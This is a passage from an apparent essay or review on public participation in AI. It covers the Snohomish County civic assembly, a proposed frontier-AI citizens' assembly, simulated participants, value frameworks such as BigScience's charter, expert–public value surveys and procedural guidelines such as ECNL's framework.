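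Young objects that random samples often produce very abstract input and may dilute the concerns of the people with most at stake. For example, if 2% of the city's residents claim rent support, a random group of 40 will contain fewer than one claimant on average, and there is about a 45% chance that it will contain none (0.98 to the power of 40). Organisers can reserve seats for claimants, but ten claimants among 40 members would still lose any simple majority vote if the other 30 opposed them.

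Those who prefer a random sample can reply that somebody has to decide who is most affected. For rent support, the list might include claimants, landlords waiting for the rent, caseworkers whose jobs may change, and people waiting for another benefit that the city could fund instead. Established organizations are likely to get on the list first. Affected people may also want things that others will have to pay for. Young concedes that community-based methods are also hard to apply to commercial products that reach countless communities.

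Bondre says that participatory projects often end up with educated, tech-savvy people because they are the easiest to reach, an outcome both sides would object to.

The two sides seem to have different decisions in mind. If a city is about to deploy a particular model, the people it will score should have priority, because they are the most likely to know how it could go wrong. For decisions about how much public money to spend on preventing errors, or what rules should apply to every department, there is a stronger case for a random sample. A city could also do both, asking claimants to list the harms and then asking a random group to weigh the cost of preventing them.

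### The Snohomish County assembly

A mini-public, which Americans often call a civic assembly, is a small group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one on AI in May and June 2026. With more than 870,000 people, the county is the largest place in the United States to have held one.

The non-profit Civic Genius ran the civic assembly on AI in Snohomish County with money from five foundations. It mailed 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains that a software tool then drew a representative sample from the replies. The sample was therefore random only among people willing to give up three weekends. Civic Genius paid each member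 $500 for about 40 hours and provided childcare.

New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the assembly's size as 40 residents, while KNKX gives 29. Barrett and Greene's *A NEW WAY TO HEAR FROM THE PUBLIC* explains that Civic Genius selected 40, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 worked on the final recommendations. Losing more than a quarter of such a small group makes it less representative. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to a more general limit, that mini-publics have usually had only tens or hundreds of members.

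Not all the members were lay people, since some worked in AI. Others arrived unsure what a large language model was. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, used AI every day and hoped to help the county get more out of it. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, described herself as "very against AI". A random sample of the general public will include some specialists, so organisers who want only lay people would have to screen them out.

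On the first weekend, members heard from academics, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, licence plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to 911 operators. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using them. On the second weekend, members acted out scenes, such as a caller with a heart attack struggling to make an automated operator understand, and began writing proposals. One group wanted the county to drop any system with an error rate above 15%, and others thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

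On the last weekend the members voted anonymously, and a proposal needed 80% to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50. Only one was unanimous: the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem. Others called for:

- an immediate, plain notice whenever residents are dealing with an AI system,
- disclosure when staff use AI to answer residents' emails,
- a manual check and a route of appeal when an algorithm's result harms a resident,
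- audits, with riskier systems audited on their own schedule,
- an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

A proposal that AI should be a tool for employees and not replace a whole department or class of job got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short of the 24 required. Eleven of the 40 people selected were absent by then, so a full assembly might well have passed it.

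Members complained about the limits of the task. Several wanted to question county staff, but the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Rhodes thought the facilitators were dismissive of the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others then wrote their own environmental recommendations in their free time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. In Young and colleagues' terms, a small self-identified public had formed within a calculated one.

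The county council passed a resolution supporting the assembly in 2025 and received its report on 8 July 2026. The local newspaper reported that the council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond (2026), *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared Mead, a councillor who sponsored the project, said beforehand that the council probably couldn't adopt everything. He told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that it would be "a disappointment" if the council just filed the proposals away. By early December there were no reports that it had adopted any of them.

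The main accounts of the assembly come from people with some connection to it. KNKX's reporter had written the stories that prompted the assembly and also spoke to its members. Barrett and Greene wrote their article in partnership with a company whose chief executive was one of the invited experts. According to the National Civic League's earlier announcement, an outside group, FIDE North America, was due to evaluate the process but also to advise on its design.

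Even if the council adopted all 35 proposals, the models would probably stay the same, because the county buys its AI from companies such as Microsoft. The county can decide whether to buy a product, what staff may do with it, what residents must be told and how often to audit it. These decisions concern deployment and oversight, so a documented link between the assembly and the council's choices would satisfy Mushkani's definition of participatory AI. But no one at the assembly could change Copilot's training data or methods. A large enough group of public buyers might persuade a vendor to change a model, but one county is unlikely to do so alone.

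A 2026 forum post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests a similar division of labour. According to the post, assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but badly suited to working out why a system failed, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set. Most of Snohomish's proposals are the kind the post recommends, although the argument over a 5% or 15% error rate shows how quickly a question about acceptable risk becomes technical.

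### A citizens' assembly on frontier AI

A much more ambitious proposal concerns frontier AI, the most capable models companies are developing. In September 2026 the heads of several leading labs said they wanted to slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, argue that agreement among chief executives won't stop the race, because each lab fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

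Their argument depends on a game called the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan, but each hunter can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter settles for a hare only if he doubts the others will keep to the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint slowdown is worth 4 to a lab, racing ahead is worth 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. The lab should slow down if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 75%. Reassurance can therefore solve the problem without a world government to force labs to slow down.

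Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires a way to check what labs are doing and a witness everyone believes. Some labs have promised to let independent evaluators in, but the labs engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which is unlikely to satisfy a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang intend the assembly to be a more credible witness.

The choice of game may be the weakest step in the argument. If racing alone were worth 5 because the winner would dominate the market, a lab would do better to race even if it were certain its rival would slow down, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than it seems if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. This is plausible, but it would persuade only leaders who believe the danger is real. An assembly would also need experts to tell it what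 was happening inside a lab, so its credibility would depend partly on theirs.

Landemore had set out a slower plan earlier in 2026, in her essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It would begin with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. People would test that draft in online discussions with each other, and national assemblies would lead to a global one that could ratify or replace it. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity.

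### Participation brokers

Most project leaders choose participants themselves instead of holding a lottery, as they did in nearly all of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviews with 18 "participation brokers" help explain how these choices are made. Brokers recruit participants, work with them, and turn their contributions into something developers can use. Ten of those interviewed worked in universities, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government. Half of the interviews concerned projects in the United States.

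The brokers had started most of the projects themselves, and they relied heavily on organisations they already knew to find participants. One advantage is that an established group can stand up to a research team more easily than a dozen strangers can, but people outside the broker's network are unlikely to hear about the project.

Brokers usually gave priority to intended users, such as doctors who would work with a diagnostic tool, and these users tended to advise while a system was being developed. Brokers found it much harder to involve people who would be affected by a system without using it. "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development," one broker said, hoping only for more transparency. Another wondered whether someone who "only consumes a product" needed to be included at all. Brokers in civil society did work with affected people, but mostly after launch,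 when those people were already frustrated with a system and tended to act as critics.

Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out projects known for collaboration, so ordinary projects probably include even fewer patients. But they did not speak to any participants, and patients might describe the obstacles differently.

They want brokers to act more like activists, teaching people about machine learning, arguing for their interests, and treating refusal and dissent as useful feedback. This may be difficult for a broker employed by the developer, who could lose their job for repeatedly reporting that participants don't want the product. The study has little evidence on this because few of its interviewees worked in industry.

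### Simulated participants

Because recruiting people is slow and expensive, some researchers and companies have proposed replacing participants with language models. A developer gives the model a description of a person, or a transcript of an interview, and instructs it to answer as that person would. The developer could then collect comments on a design from a thousand simulated residents overnight.

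The best-known test of simulated people's accuracy had fairly encouraging results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their own answers, the simulation would get about 68% right. Newer models may do better. But the method requires a two-hour interview with each person, so researchers still have to recruit people.

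Other evidence is less favourable. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. They also tended to be less diverse than the moral views of people around the world. This evidence is indirect, because a model may express different values when it plays a particular person. It is still worrying for anyone who wants to simulate a minority whose views are poorly represented in the training data.

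A survey also has fixed questions, whereas participatory projects often depend on things the organisers didn't think to ask about. Hillary Moralez came to the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county's use of AI altogether, but by the end she saw its value for services such as translation. Her first answer would have been fairly easy to predict, but the survey results are little guide to predicting how three weekends with 28 other people would change it. Tang has said of fully simulated deliberation, "We're not there, and neither should we rush to get there."

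More accurate simulations would not answer every objection. In *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), Agnew and colleagues argue that substituting models for people conflicts with the reasons for involving people, including representation and inclusion. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels make a related criticism in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. A simulation cannot consent to a system on anyone's behalf, because nobody has authorised it to. When Māori speakers declined to share their recordings, companies had to do without them, but a developer could ignore a simulated speaker's refusal or change the prompt and ask again.

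Simulating people is probably better than consulting nobody when testing workshop questions before real people arrive. It becomes a problem if a company counts the simulations as participants, because it could then announce that thousands of claimants had helped design its system when no claimant had heard of it.

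## Values agreed before a project begins

Besides recruiting the right people, a project has to settle what the organisers owe them and what everyone is trying to build. Some projects try to settle part of this early with pre-agreed values, which are commitments about the project's aims or conduct set before the participatory work begins.

Writers on participatory AI use the word "values" for at least three kinds of promise, and a project can keep any one of them while breaking the other two. If the city with the rent-support model says it values fairness, it may mean that it will pay all 30 claimants the same for their evenings, that the model will not wrongly flag one ethnic group's applications more often than another's, or that claimants and programmers will have an equal say in the design.

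### Promises about how to treat participants

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, a resource for companies that want to involve the public, includes a values framework of nine statements. Slightly shortened, they are:

- Public participation is not good in itself and can be coercive.
- It cannot fix an inherently harmful product.
- It does not automatically bring in marginalised people or diverse views.
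- Organisers should not treat the public as one block, or as a set of isolated individuals.
- No single approach suits every project.
- Organisers should meet participants "where they are".
- People should not have to take part in order to protect their rights or well-being.
- Organisers cannot count on trust, either at the start or as a result.
- Doing this well takes training and expertise.

Several of these are more warnings than values, but the actions listed under each one turn them into commitments. For instance, before recruiting anyone, a team should agree on the purpose of the exercise and how it may use the findings. It should also have a clear process for responding if participants identify a direct harm to the public, with withdrawal from the project as one option. This is the closest the framework comes to giving participants a veto, though the company still judges whether the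 harm is clear. The guidance accepts that handing full power to participants "may not be an option" for a business.

A task force of experts from universities, civil society and large technology companies began work on the guidance in 2023, and Partnership on AI launched it in April 2025. An earlier public draft, *Global Task Force Operating Assumptions on Stakeholder Engagement*, set out the members' assumptions so that readers could decide whether to adopt them. The nine statements are therefore optional for companies.

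### Requirements for the finished system

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

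These concern the system and the organisation that runs it. The group did recommend consulting people whom a system may affect, but a developer could meet most of the seven requirements without ever speaking to a layperson. (Constitutions written from public input, which are lists of principles for a chatbot's behaviour, are values in this sense too.)

### Principles for the method

The framework that Elmqvist and colleagues published in 2025 has five principles for how designers and users should work together. The first is mutual learning, familiar from the Scandinavian projects. The second, future alternatives, means exploring several possible technologies instead of treating one as inevitable. The third, artifact ecologies, means that designers need to understand the tools and habits people already have, because a new system will join them. The fourth, empowerment and mediation, means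 building tools that strengthen groups as well as individuals. The last is emancipatory practices and democracy, which means that designers should support people with less power, because those affected by a design have conflicting interests.

Elmqvist and colleagues took all five principles from earlier writing on participatory design and do not claim that they are new. A group at Aarhus University began meeting in autumn 2024 and held seven workshops in 2025. In May 2025 it had a list of nine parallels between the automation of the 1970s and AI, which it later cut to five principles. It dropped "measuring success" because it considered success an outcome of participation, not a commitment. This reasoning is consistent, but the framework now has no principle requiring a team to check whether participation changed anything.

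The group paired the principles with four design challenges, which it drew from its members' own research:

- **Specialization:** developers shape an AI system indirectly, through data, so lay people find its behaviour hard to predict or contest.
- **Multimodality and distributed ecosystems:** people often cannot trace where their voice recordings, pictures or sensor readings go.
- **Emergent behaviour:** the same input can produce different outputs, so a community has to keep deciding what is acceptable.
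- **Human augmentation:** somebody has to decide how much of a task to hand over to the machine.

Elmqvist and colleagues admit that a method from 1970s Scandinavia could impose one region's idea of democracy on everyone else.

### The Aarhus principles in five projects

After settling the framework, the group chose five case studies from projects that at least one author already knew. The case studies can't confirm the principles, but they give some idea of what a principle means once a project is under way.

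Participants had more influence over a model in the education project than in the other projects. Danish high-school students labelled the sentiment of sentences in Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and discussed their disagreements in class. The project pooled the labels from several classes, trained models on them and gave the models to the schools. Deciding what counts as a sad sentence takes knowledge of literature, so the students could approach the technology through a subject they already studied. The community of teachers has not yet grown beyond the pilot school.

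Thirty graphic designers and music producers described learning to use AI tools by trial and error, without any contact with the developers. Pairs of designers also tried a prototype that generated visual concepts. They welcomed its suggestions while brainstorming but set them aside when choosing and refining an idea.

The Wikipedia project built Wikinsert, a browser extension that colours the sentences in an article where a link to another article might fit. Editors decide whether to act on these suggestions and make any changes themselves. Only five editors tested it, all of whom had already been involved in AI development on Wikipedia.

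A startup that sells local weather forecasts to farmers put a farmer on its advisory board and held workshops on its prototypes. Its maps showed each forecast's uncertainty, which made them more accurate than the sharp radar images farmers were used to. But the company found that users might take the unfamiliar look as a sign of lower quality, so it redesigned the maps as a compromise. The startup is apparently Cordulus, where three of the paper's authors work, so the favourable account of its methods comes partly from inside the company.

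At LEGO, workers who measure bricks for defects turned down augmented-reality glasses and got a display built into the table, with arrows showing where to measure. The researchers alone chose the AI methods. Elmqvist and colleagues list the project under the principle of "emancipatory practices and democracy" because workers had less need to consult manuals and supervisors, although they concede that it had no "deep democracy aspects". The principle excludes few projects if reducing workers' questions to supervisors is enough to satisfy it.

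### A charter that contributors wrote for themselves

BigScience, a research collaboration made up mostly of volunteers, spent 2021 and 2022 building BLOOM, a large language model covering dozens of languages. Its contributors wrote an ethical charter for the project. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, the charter emphasises inclusivity and diversity, openness and reproducibility, and responsibility.

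BigScience treated some values as ends in themselves and others as means to those ends. Members could replace a means, such as working across disciplines, if they found a better one. They did not rank the ends, but borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties coexist without having to become alike.

Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) describe in *BigScience* how contributors drafted the project's values by alternating fortnightly calls with written comments, partly because discussions about definitions became emotional. Few people joined in until a first draft existed. The group adopted the latest version by questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but left less room for nuance. Experts in ethics and law made a final revision, and any member could object to a value.

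When the contributors began drafting the charter, the request for time on a French public supercomputer had already named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. People who disagreed with openness presumably didn't sign up. The contributors were also not a lay group. More than 1,200 people registered, but most of the 24 who answered a survey at the end had a background in computer science. They wrote the charter after the project had begun but before the model existed, since the text refers to it as a "future" model.

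| Values | Who agreed them | When | What they govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's nine statements | Task force of experts, some from large technology companies | 2023–25 | Treatment of participants |
| EU requirements | 52 experts appointed by the Commission | 2018–19 | The finished system |
| Aarhus principles | Researchers, for work like their own | 2024–25 | The design method |
| BigScience charter | The project's contributors | 2021–22 | Both the conduct and the results of one project |

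### The argument for agreeing values first

Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, argues that people should set up accountability structures together before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, because its effects may become visible only after long use. The broader argument for agreeing on values first is that developers usually have more power than participants and, without a prior agreement, will set the terms as the work proceeds. Participants can use a written commitment to hold developers to what they agreed.

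Developers generally have more power, but how much more depends on what participants can withhold. The farmers were paying customers, so the startup had a commercial reason to redraw its maps. The LEGO workers could refuse the glasses but had no say in the model. Unlike the Māori speakers, who kept their recordings, rent-support claimants can withhold very little, so they have the most to gain from a commitment made before the project begins, if it works.

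The claim that developers set the terms whenever values are missing is harder to test, because it would take two similar projects, one with agreed values and one without. BigScience complicates the claim, because it had written values and made decisions by consensus, yet time limits still shaped much of the work. Akiki and colleagues write that contributors should have worked out how to govern data before they looked for any. Their time on the supercomputer was limited, so they did much of this work in parallel. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, the company Hugging Face often solved the problem with its own resources, so the best-resourced member had the most influence at those moments despite the project's charter.

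Wikipedia may be a more encouraging case. The Wikinsert team decided against automatic editing, which Elmqvist and colleagues credit to both the Wikimedia Foundation's "humans-first" AI strategy and conversations with editors. It isn't clear how much the strategy itself mattered.

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that participants can hold developers to what they have written. BigScience declared its members individually and collectively accountable, but its charter sets no penalty. Some of the charter's values gained legal force through the BigScience RAIL License, which lets people use BLOOM freely except for certain purposes that the community considered too risky. However, the license applies to the model's users rather than its developers.

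Agreed values are also more useful when they are worded so that anyone can check whether the city has kept them, as in "The city will not switch the model on until it has published a reply to every objection". A claimant can do nothing with "the city respects claimants". If the commitment is also in the vendor's contract or a council resolution, somebody may be able to enforce it.

### Objections and replies

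One objection is that values are too abstract to show a programmer what to build. Stimson and Raper (2024), in a paper also called *Participatory AI*, imagine a service robot in a care home where one resident values honesty above everything else. They ask whether the robot must only avoid deceiving people or must be positively honest with them. If another resident, who has dementia, asks when his late wife is coming to visit, the robot could change the subject without lying, but few people would call that honest.

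A defender can reply that values don't have to produce requirements on their own. Designers can use "honesty" to choose which situations to raise with the residents, and a dozen answers about particular cases would give a programmer something to work with. The nine statements from Partnership on AI are similarly usable because each comes with example actions. This seems right, but it means that designers still have to work through particular cases after a value is agreed.

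Gautam also warns that people who discuss only high-level values may agree on a system that depends on surveillance they don't know about. Everyone in the care home might agree on "safety" without realising that the robot would film their bedrooms at night.

Stimson and Raper object that a list of stakeholders' values doesn't tell designers what to do when those values conflict. Ranking the values in advance is probably unwise, because people's priorities can depend on what the system is for. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked Americans what developers should do when fairness and performance conflict. Respondents tended to put performance first for a system that predicts disease and fairness first for one that predicts whether people will repay a loan.

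It may be better to agree on who will decide when values conflict, and how. BigScience faced a conflict between openness and responsible use. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the project explains that the two may cause friction but are not mutually exclusive, and that its licence was an attempt to balance them. People who think any restriction on use makes a model less open would not see that balance as neutral.

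A more basic worry is that values fixed at the start prejudge what participation should discover. If the weather startup had committed to showing the full uncertainty of every forecast for the sake of transparency, it could not have learned much from the farmers' reactions. The usual answer is to make values revisable, as BigScience did. But a developer can abuse a clause that allows revision, so promises it can rewrite on its own don't protect participants. It makes sense to let design goals change as people learn, but require participants' consent before changing any promise about how the developer will treat them.

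Finally, outsiders may have chosen the values. None of the four sets in the table came from the lay people whom a particular system would affect. Organisers can fairly answer that someone has to write a draft before participants can be invited, and that participants could amend it in their first session. This is better than presenting them with a finished list, but they may still change little, because people at a first meeting, in a company's building and paid by it for the evening, may not want to seem difficult. Partnership on AI's own guidance includes a warning that participants can feel compelled to support whatever a company suggests.

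### When a community rejects the value

Open data is a good test of values agreed in advance, because many researchers regard openness as plainly right. It lets others check results and prevents a few companies from keeping the data to themselves. Suppose a project committed to openness wants to include te reo Māori, the Māori language, using the recordings that its speakers declined to share. Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster behind the recordings, bases its data licence on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It looks after the data on behalf of the people it came from, and other uses should benefit Māori. Indigenous data specialists made a similar claim more generally in the CARE principles, published in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They wrote the principles partly in response to an open-data standard that did not address who should hold power over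 data.

The project can't be unconditionally open and also include the recordings. It could leave the language out, train on the recordings without releasing them, or help the community build its own model. If it leaves the language out, the model will serve speakers of that language badly. Training on unreleased data makes the results harder for others to check, and the community would have to trust the project to keep its word.

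If openness is meant to spread power, it may not even support release in this case, because companies with more computing power could take most of the gain, as with Masakhane's translation tools. That argument is harder to use here because BigScience had made openness an end in itself, but the project had also listed inclusivity and responsibility without ranking the three. Akiki and colleagues also warn against "helicopter research", in which distant institutions develop resources for other people's languages entirely under their own direction. They would probably take the community's side, or at least see the problem.

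There is a strong case for respecting the community's refusal, because the community never agreed to the value that the project would be applying to it. Wrongly leaving a language out is also easier to correct than wrongly including it, since a project can add a language later but can't recall recordings once thousands of people have downloaded them.

Who may refuse remains a difficult question. Some Māori developers might want the recordings to be open, and Partnership on AI rightly cautions in its guidance that belonging to a group doesn't give a person authority to speak for it. A claim to that authority is most convincing where a people has institutions that its members recognise, and weaker where a project team just asked whichever speaker they knew.

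Communities don't all want the same thing. Elmqvist and colleagues generally favour arrangements in which users own and share their data. The farmers in their own case study didn't want details of their fields made public, because this could affect prices and competition. They let the startup own the weather stations and the data in return for better forecasts. The researchers deserve credit for reporting a result that conflicts with their own position. It is less certain that the farmers preferred company ownership, because there is no sign that anyone offered them an alternative, such as a cooperative that would hold the data for them.

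### Values that emerge during the work

Two design traditions differ in how much is settled at the start. In value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, designers identify everyone a technology affects, including people who will never use it. They work out which values are at stake, study how those people understand them, and examine which technical features support or undermine each one. They often begin with a list of widely held values such as privacy, autonomy and informed consent.

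Values-led participatory design starts without such a list. Ole Sejer Iversen and Kim Halskov, who later co-wrote the Aarhus framework, set it out with Tuck Wah Leong around 2010. Values emerge as people work together, develop as they try out ideas, and become firmer when participants relate them to their own lives. For example, nobody had decided beforehand that AI should stay out of the graphic designers' final choices. The designers came to that view by using the AI prototype.

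A ready-made list of values helps people consider values they would otherwise think of too late. A job applicant, for example, may never mention the right to an explanation because she doesn't know that software has read her CV. But a list also makes it easy for designers to overlook values that aren't on it. Values that emerge in a workshop are closer to participants' own concerns, but they also depend on who spoke most and what the facilitator wrote down.

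In practice, value sensitive design and values-led participatory design are closer than they sound. The first includes research that can change the list of values, and the second rests on a commitment to democracy that participants aren't asked to approve. A project can also combine them. Before the first workshop, the city could promise claimants pay, a published reply to every objection and the right to leave, since promises about pay or replies are of little use if they are made halfway through. The claimants could then work out what fairness should mean in the model, a definition that may well be better if it isn't settled at the start.

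### Whose values differ

Who chooses the values for an AI system matters more if developers and the public want different things. Jakesch and colleagues tested whether they do by surveying three groups: a sample matched to the US census (516 respondents); crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data (607); and AI practitioners (140). These counts exclude people who failed attention checks. Each respondent picked the five most important of twelve values.

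In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely than the public to pick safety or performance and more likely to pick fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. When respondents then rated seven values for particular systems, such as a bank's loan model, practitioners generally gave lower ratings. After accounting for people's backgrounds, the gap was roughly 6 to 10 points on a 100-point scale for five of the seven values, including fairness, even though practitioners had been more likely to pick it.

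Part of the difference between practitioners and the public comes from who works in AI. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important, and the practitioner sample had fewer of both. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. About 52% of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this explains about 27% of the gap in how the two groups viewed fairness.

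These results suggest that public input may not make AI fairer. The census-matched sample split almost evenly when fairness conflicted with performance, and people who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to choose fairness. A developer who followed the public's priorities might build a safer and more private system that treated people less equally. But fairness is abstract in a survey, and someone who has just been denied a loan by a model could well feel more strongly about it.

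The survey has other limits. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of their original 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter. They also built the list of values mostly from existing ethics guidelines, so the public could rank the experts' values but not add any. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, adds that such surveys give little information about why people prioritise one value over another.

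Newer surveys mostly compare attitudes to AI rather than lists of values, but they also find a gap between experts and the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, with each person rating 15. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a development overall, so better information about the size of a risk might not bring the two groups' views closer. The groups were fairly close on medical diagnosis and criminal uses of AI, and further apart on AI that decides legal cases or takes part in political decisions.

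For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners. Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted material without the owner's explicit consent, and 4% were in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. The survey also found that 83% of the public saw AI's present effect on society as negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. The respondents were mostly Europeans recruited through university mailing lists, Reddit and similar routes, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the 27-point gap in support for training without consent is hard to attribute to sampling alone.

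Elites sometimes care at least as much about participation as the public does. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared prominent figures in AI with members of the US public and found that the older figures put more emphasis on developing AI democratically. The public tended to focus less on governance and worried about jobs and inequality. People may reasonably care more about keeping their jobs than about helping to design the software that threatens them.

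Asking a language model what people value is a risky substitute for such surveys. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared several models' judgements with those of a representative US sample and of AI practitioners, and found that the models were generally closer to the practitioners. Those models are now old, and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was closer to the public. But a team that used a model to check its own values could still easily mistake the model's agreement for the public's.

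People's general outlook doesn't predict their views on AI well either. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data to sort 40,960 people from 24 country samples into eleven groups by their broader values, leaving out anything about AI. The share who thought AI would be good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within groups. Two claimants with the same religion, politics and view of authority could easily disagree about whether the city should use a model to score them.

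## Procedural guidelines and the case studies that test them

People who agree on a value can still disagree about what to do next, so some projects also follow procedural guidelines, which specify whom to involve, when, how and with what authority. These guidelines are meant for use in every project or case study. Suppose the city with the rent-support model lists "listening to claimants" among its values. A guideline might require the benefits manager to meet the claimants' association twice before the city signs a contract. It might also let the association remove any piece of information from the model, and give the manager four weeks to publish each objection with a reply.

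The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* applies the city's participation rules, which cover all its projects, to AI. Staff must be clear from the start about what residents can discuss, what role they have and what will happen to their input. Afterwards, staff must explain their choices honestly. The rules leave each project to decide how much authority residents have, since staff could satisfy them by announcing that residents will only advise.

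### End users at five stages of development

Stimson and Raper wrote their method for developers, who in their view had plenty of ethical principles but no procedure for applying them. They start from the waterfall method, a traditional way of building software in five stages. (Many teams now use "agile" versions, which return to earlier stages when necessary.) At each stage they give end users something to do:

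1. Requirements analysis: developers and end users get to know each other's perspectives, for example by writing short stories together. They discuss why anyone needs the system and whom it would benefit. End users decide whether the product meets the requirements, a decision that normally belongs to a manager called the product owner.
2. Design: end users attend several feedback sessions. The business analyst and the technical architect defer to them on how well the design reflects the requirements.
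3. Development: programmers keep revising prototypes in response to feedback. People can skip this stage, but developers stay in touch so that they can rejoin later.
4. Testing: professional testers share what they know about how products break, and watch how end users handle this one.
5. Maintenance: end users join periodic checks if they want to.

This gives participants a lot of authority, including over how much they take part. In Stimson and Raper's example, people who need an accessible website become its product owners. But the example is hypothetical, and a website is an easier case than a trained model. A tester can check whether a page's text is easy to read, but nobody can list in advance everything a model should do. The five stages also don't include a separate one for collecting data or training a model.

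*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-phase procedure that fills some of these gaps. Citizens review summaries of the data and reports of the model's errors while developers are still training it. The project must also decide what would trigger the model's withdrawal and who pays for audits. Nobody has tested this procedure in practice either. The workshops behind it involved 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, but no lay citizens.

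A more basic problem with Stimson and Raper's method is that it is unclear who the end users are. They define end users as the people a product would affect, but also write that only people who would use it can judge its quality. For a website these are usually the same people, but with the rent-support model, caseworkers use the system and claimants are affected by its results, so the two groups could reach opposite judgments. The method has no rule for settling such disagreements, although Stimson and Raper criticise lists of values for lacking one.

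The guidelines cover records in less detail, apart from asking researchers to explain their choices about who is in the room. They cite a robot-design workshop, reported in 2015, where five researchers met three participants because two others were absent. They suggest that the participants might have felt less like research subjects if some of the researchers had left.

### ECNL's framework and the Situate AI Guidebook

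The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside wrote a longer guideline for companies, public bodies and charities. More than 300 individuals and groups contributed to it from 2021 onwards. ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) has three elements: a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact.

A shared purpose is one that matters to participants as well as the organiser. Organisers then follow four steps: they identify worries and limitations, decide when to involve people, decide whom to involve, and choose methods. For the first step, ECNL lists typical worries. For example, participants may think that nothing will change, and developers may think that the project will take twice as long. To decide whom to involve, a team answers six questions, starting with whose daily life will change, and places each group on a grid according to how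 much the system affects the group and how much influence the group has.

ECNL's example of a completed grid shows why teams shouldn't copy one. It sensibly places migrants facing risk assessments at a border under high impact and low influence. But it places groups with little knowledge of AI, such as elderly communities, under low impact, which would be wrong for a model that checks pension claims.

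Visible impact has five phases: winning support inside the organisation, analysing what people said, communicating about it, acting on it, and evaluating the process. For the first phase, ECNL advises organisers to map their colleagues by influence and by support for the project, and to try to understand the sceptics before the findings arrive, because it expects participants to raise things that staff won't want to hear.

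ECNL wants participants to share ownership at every stage, but the organiser still decides how much power to give them. ECNL asks organisers to state any limits before the process begins, so that people can decline to take part. It also recommends public change logs that record how a product develops.

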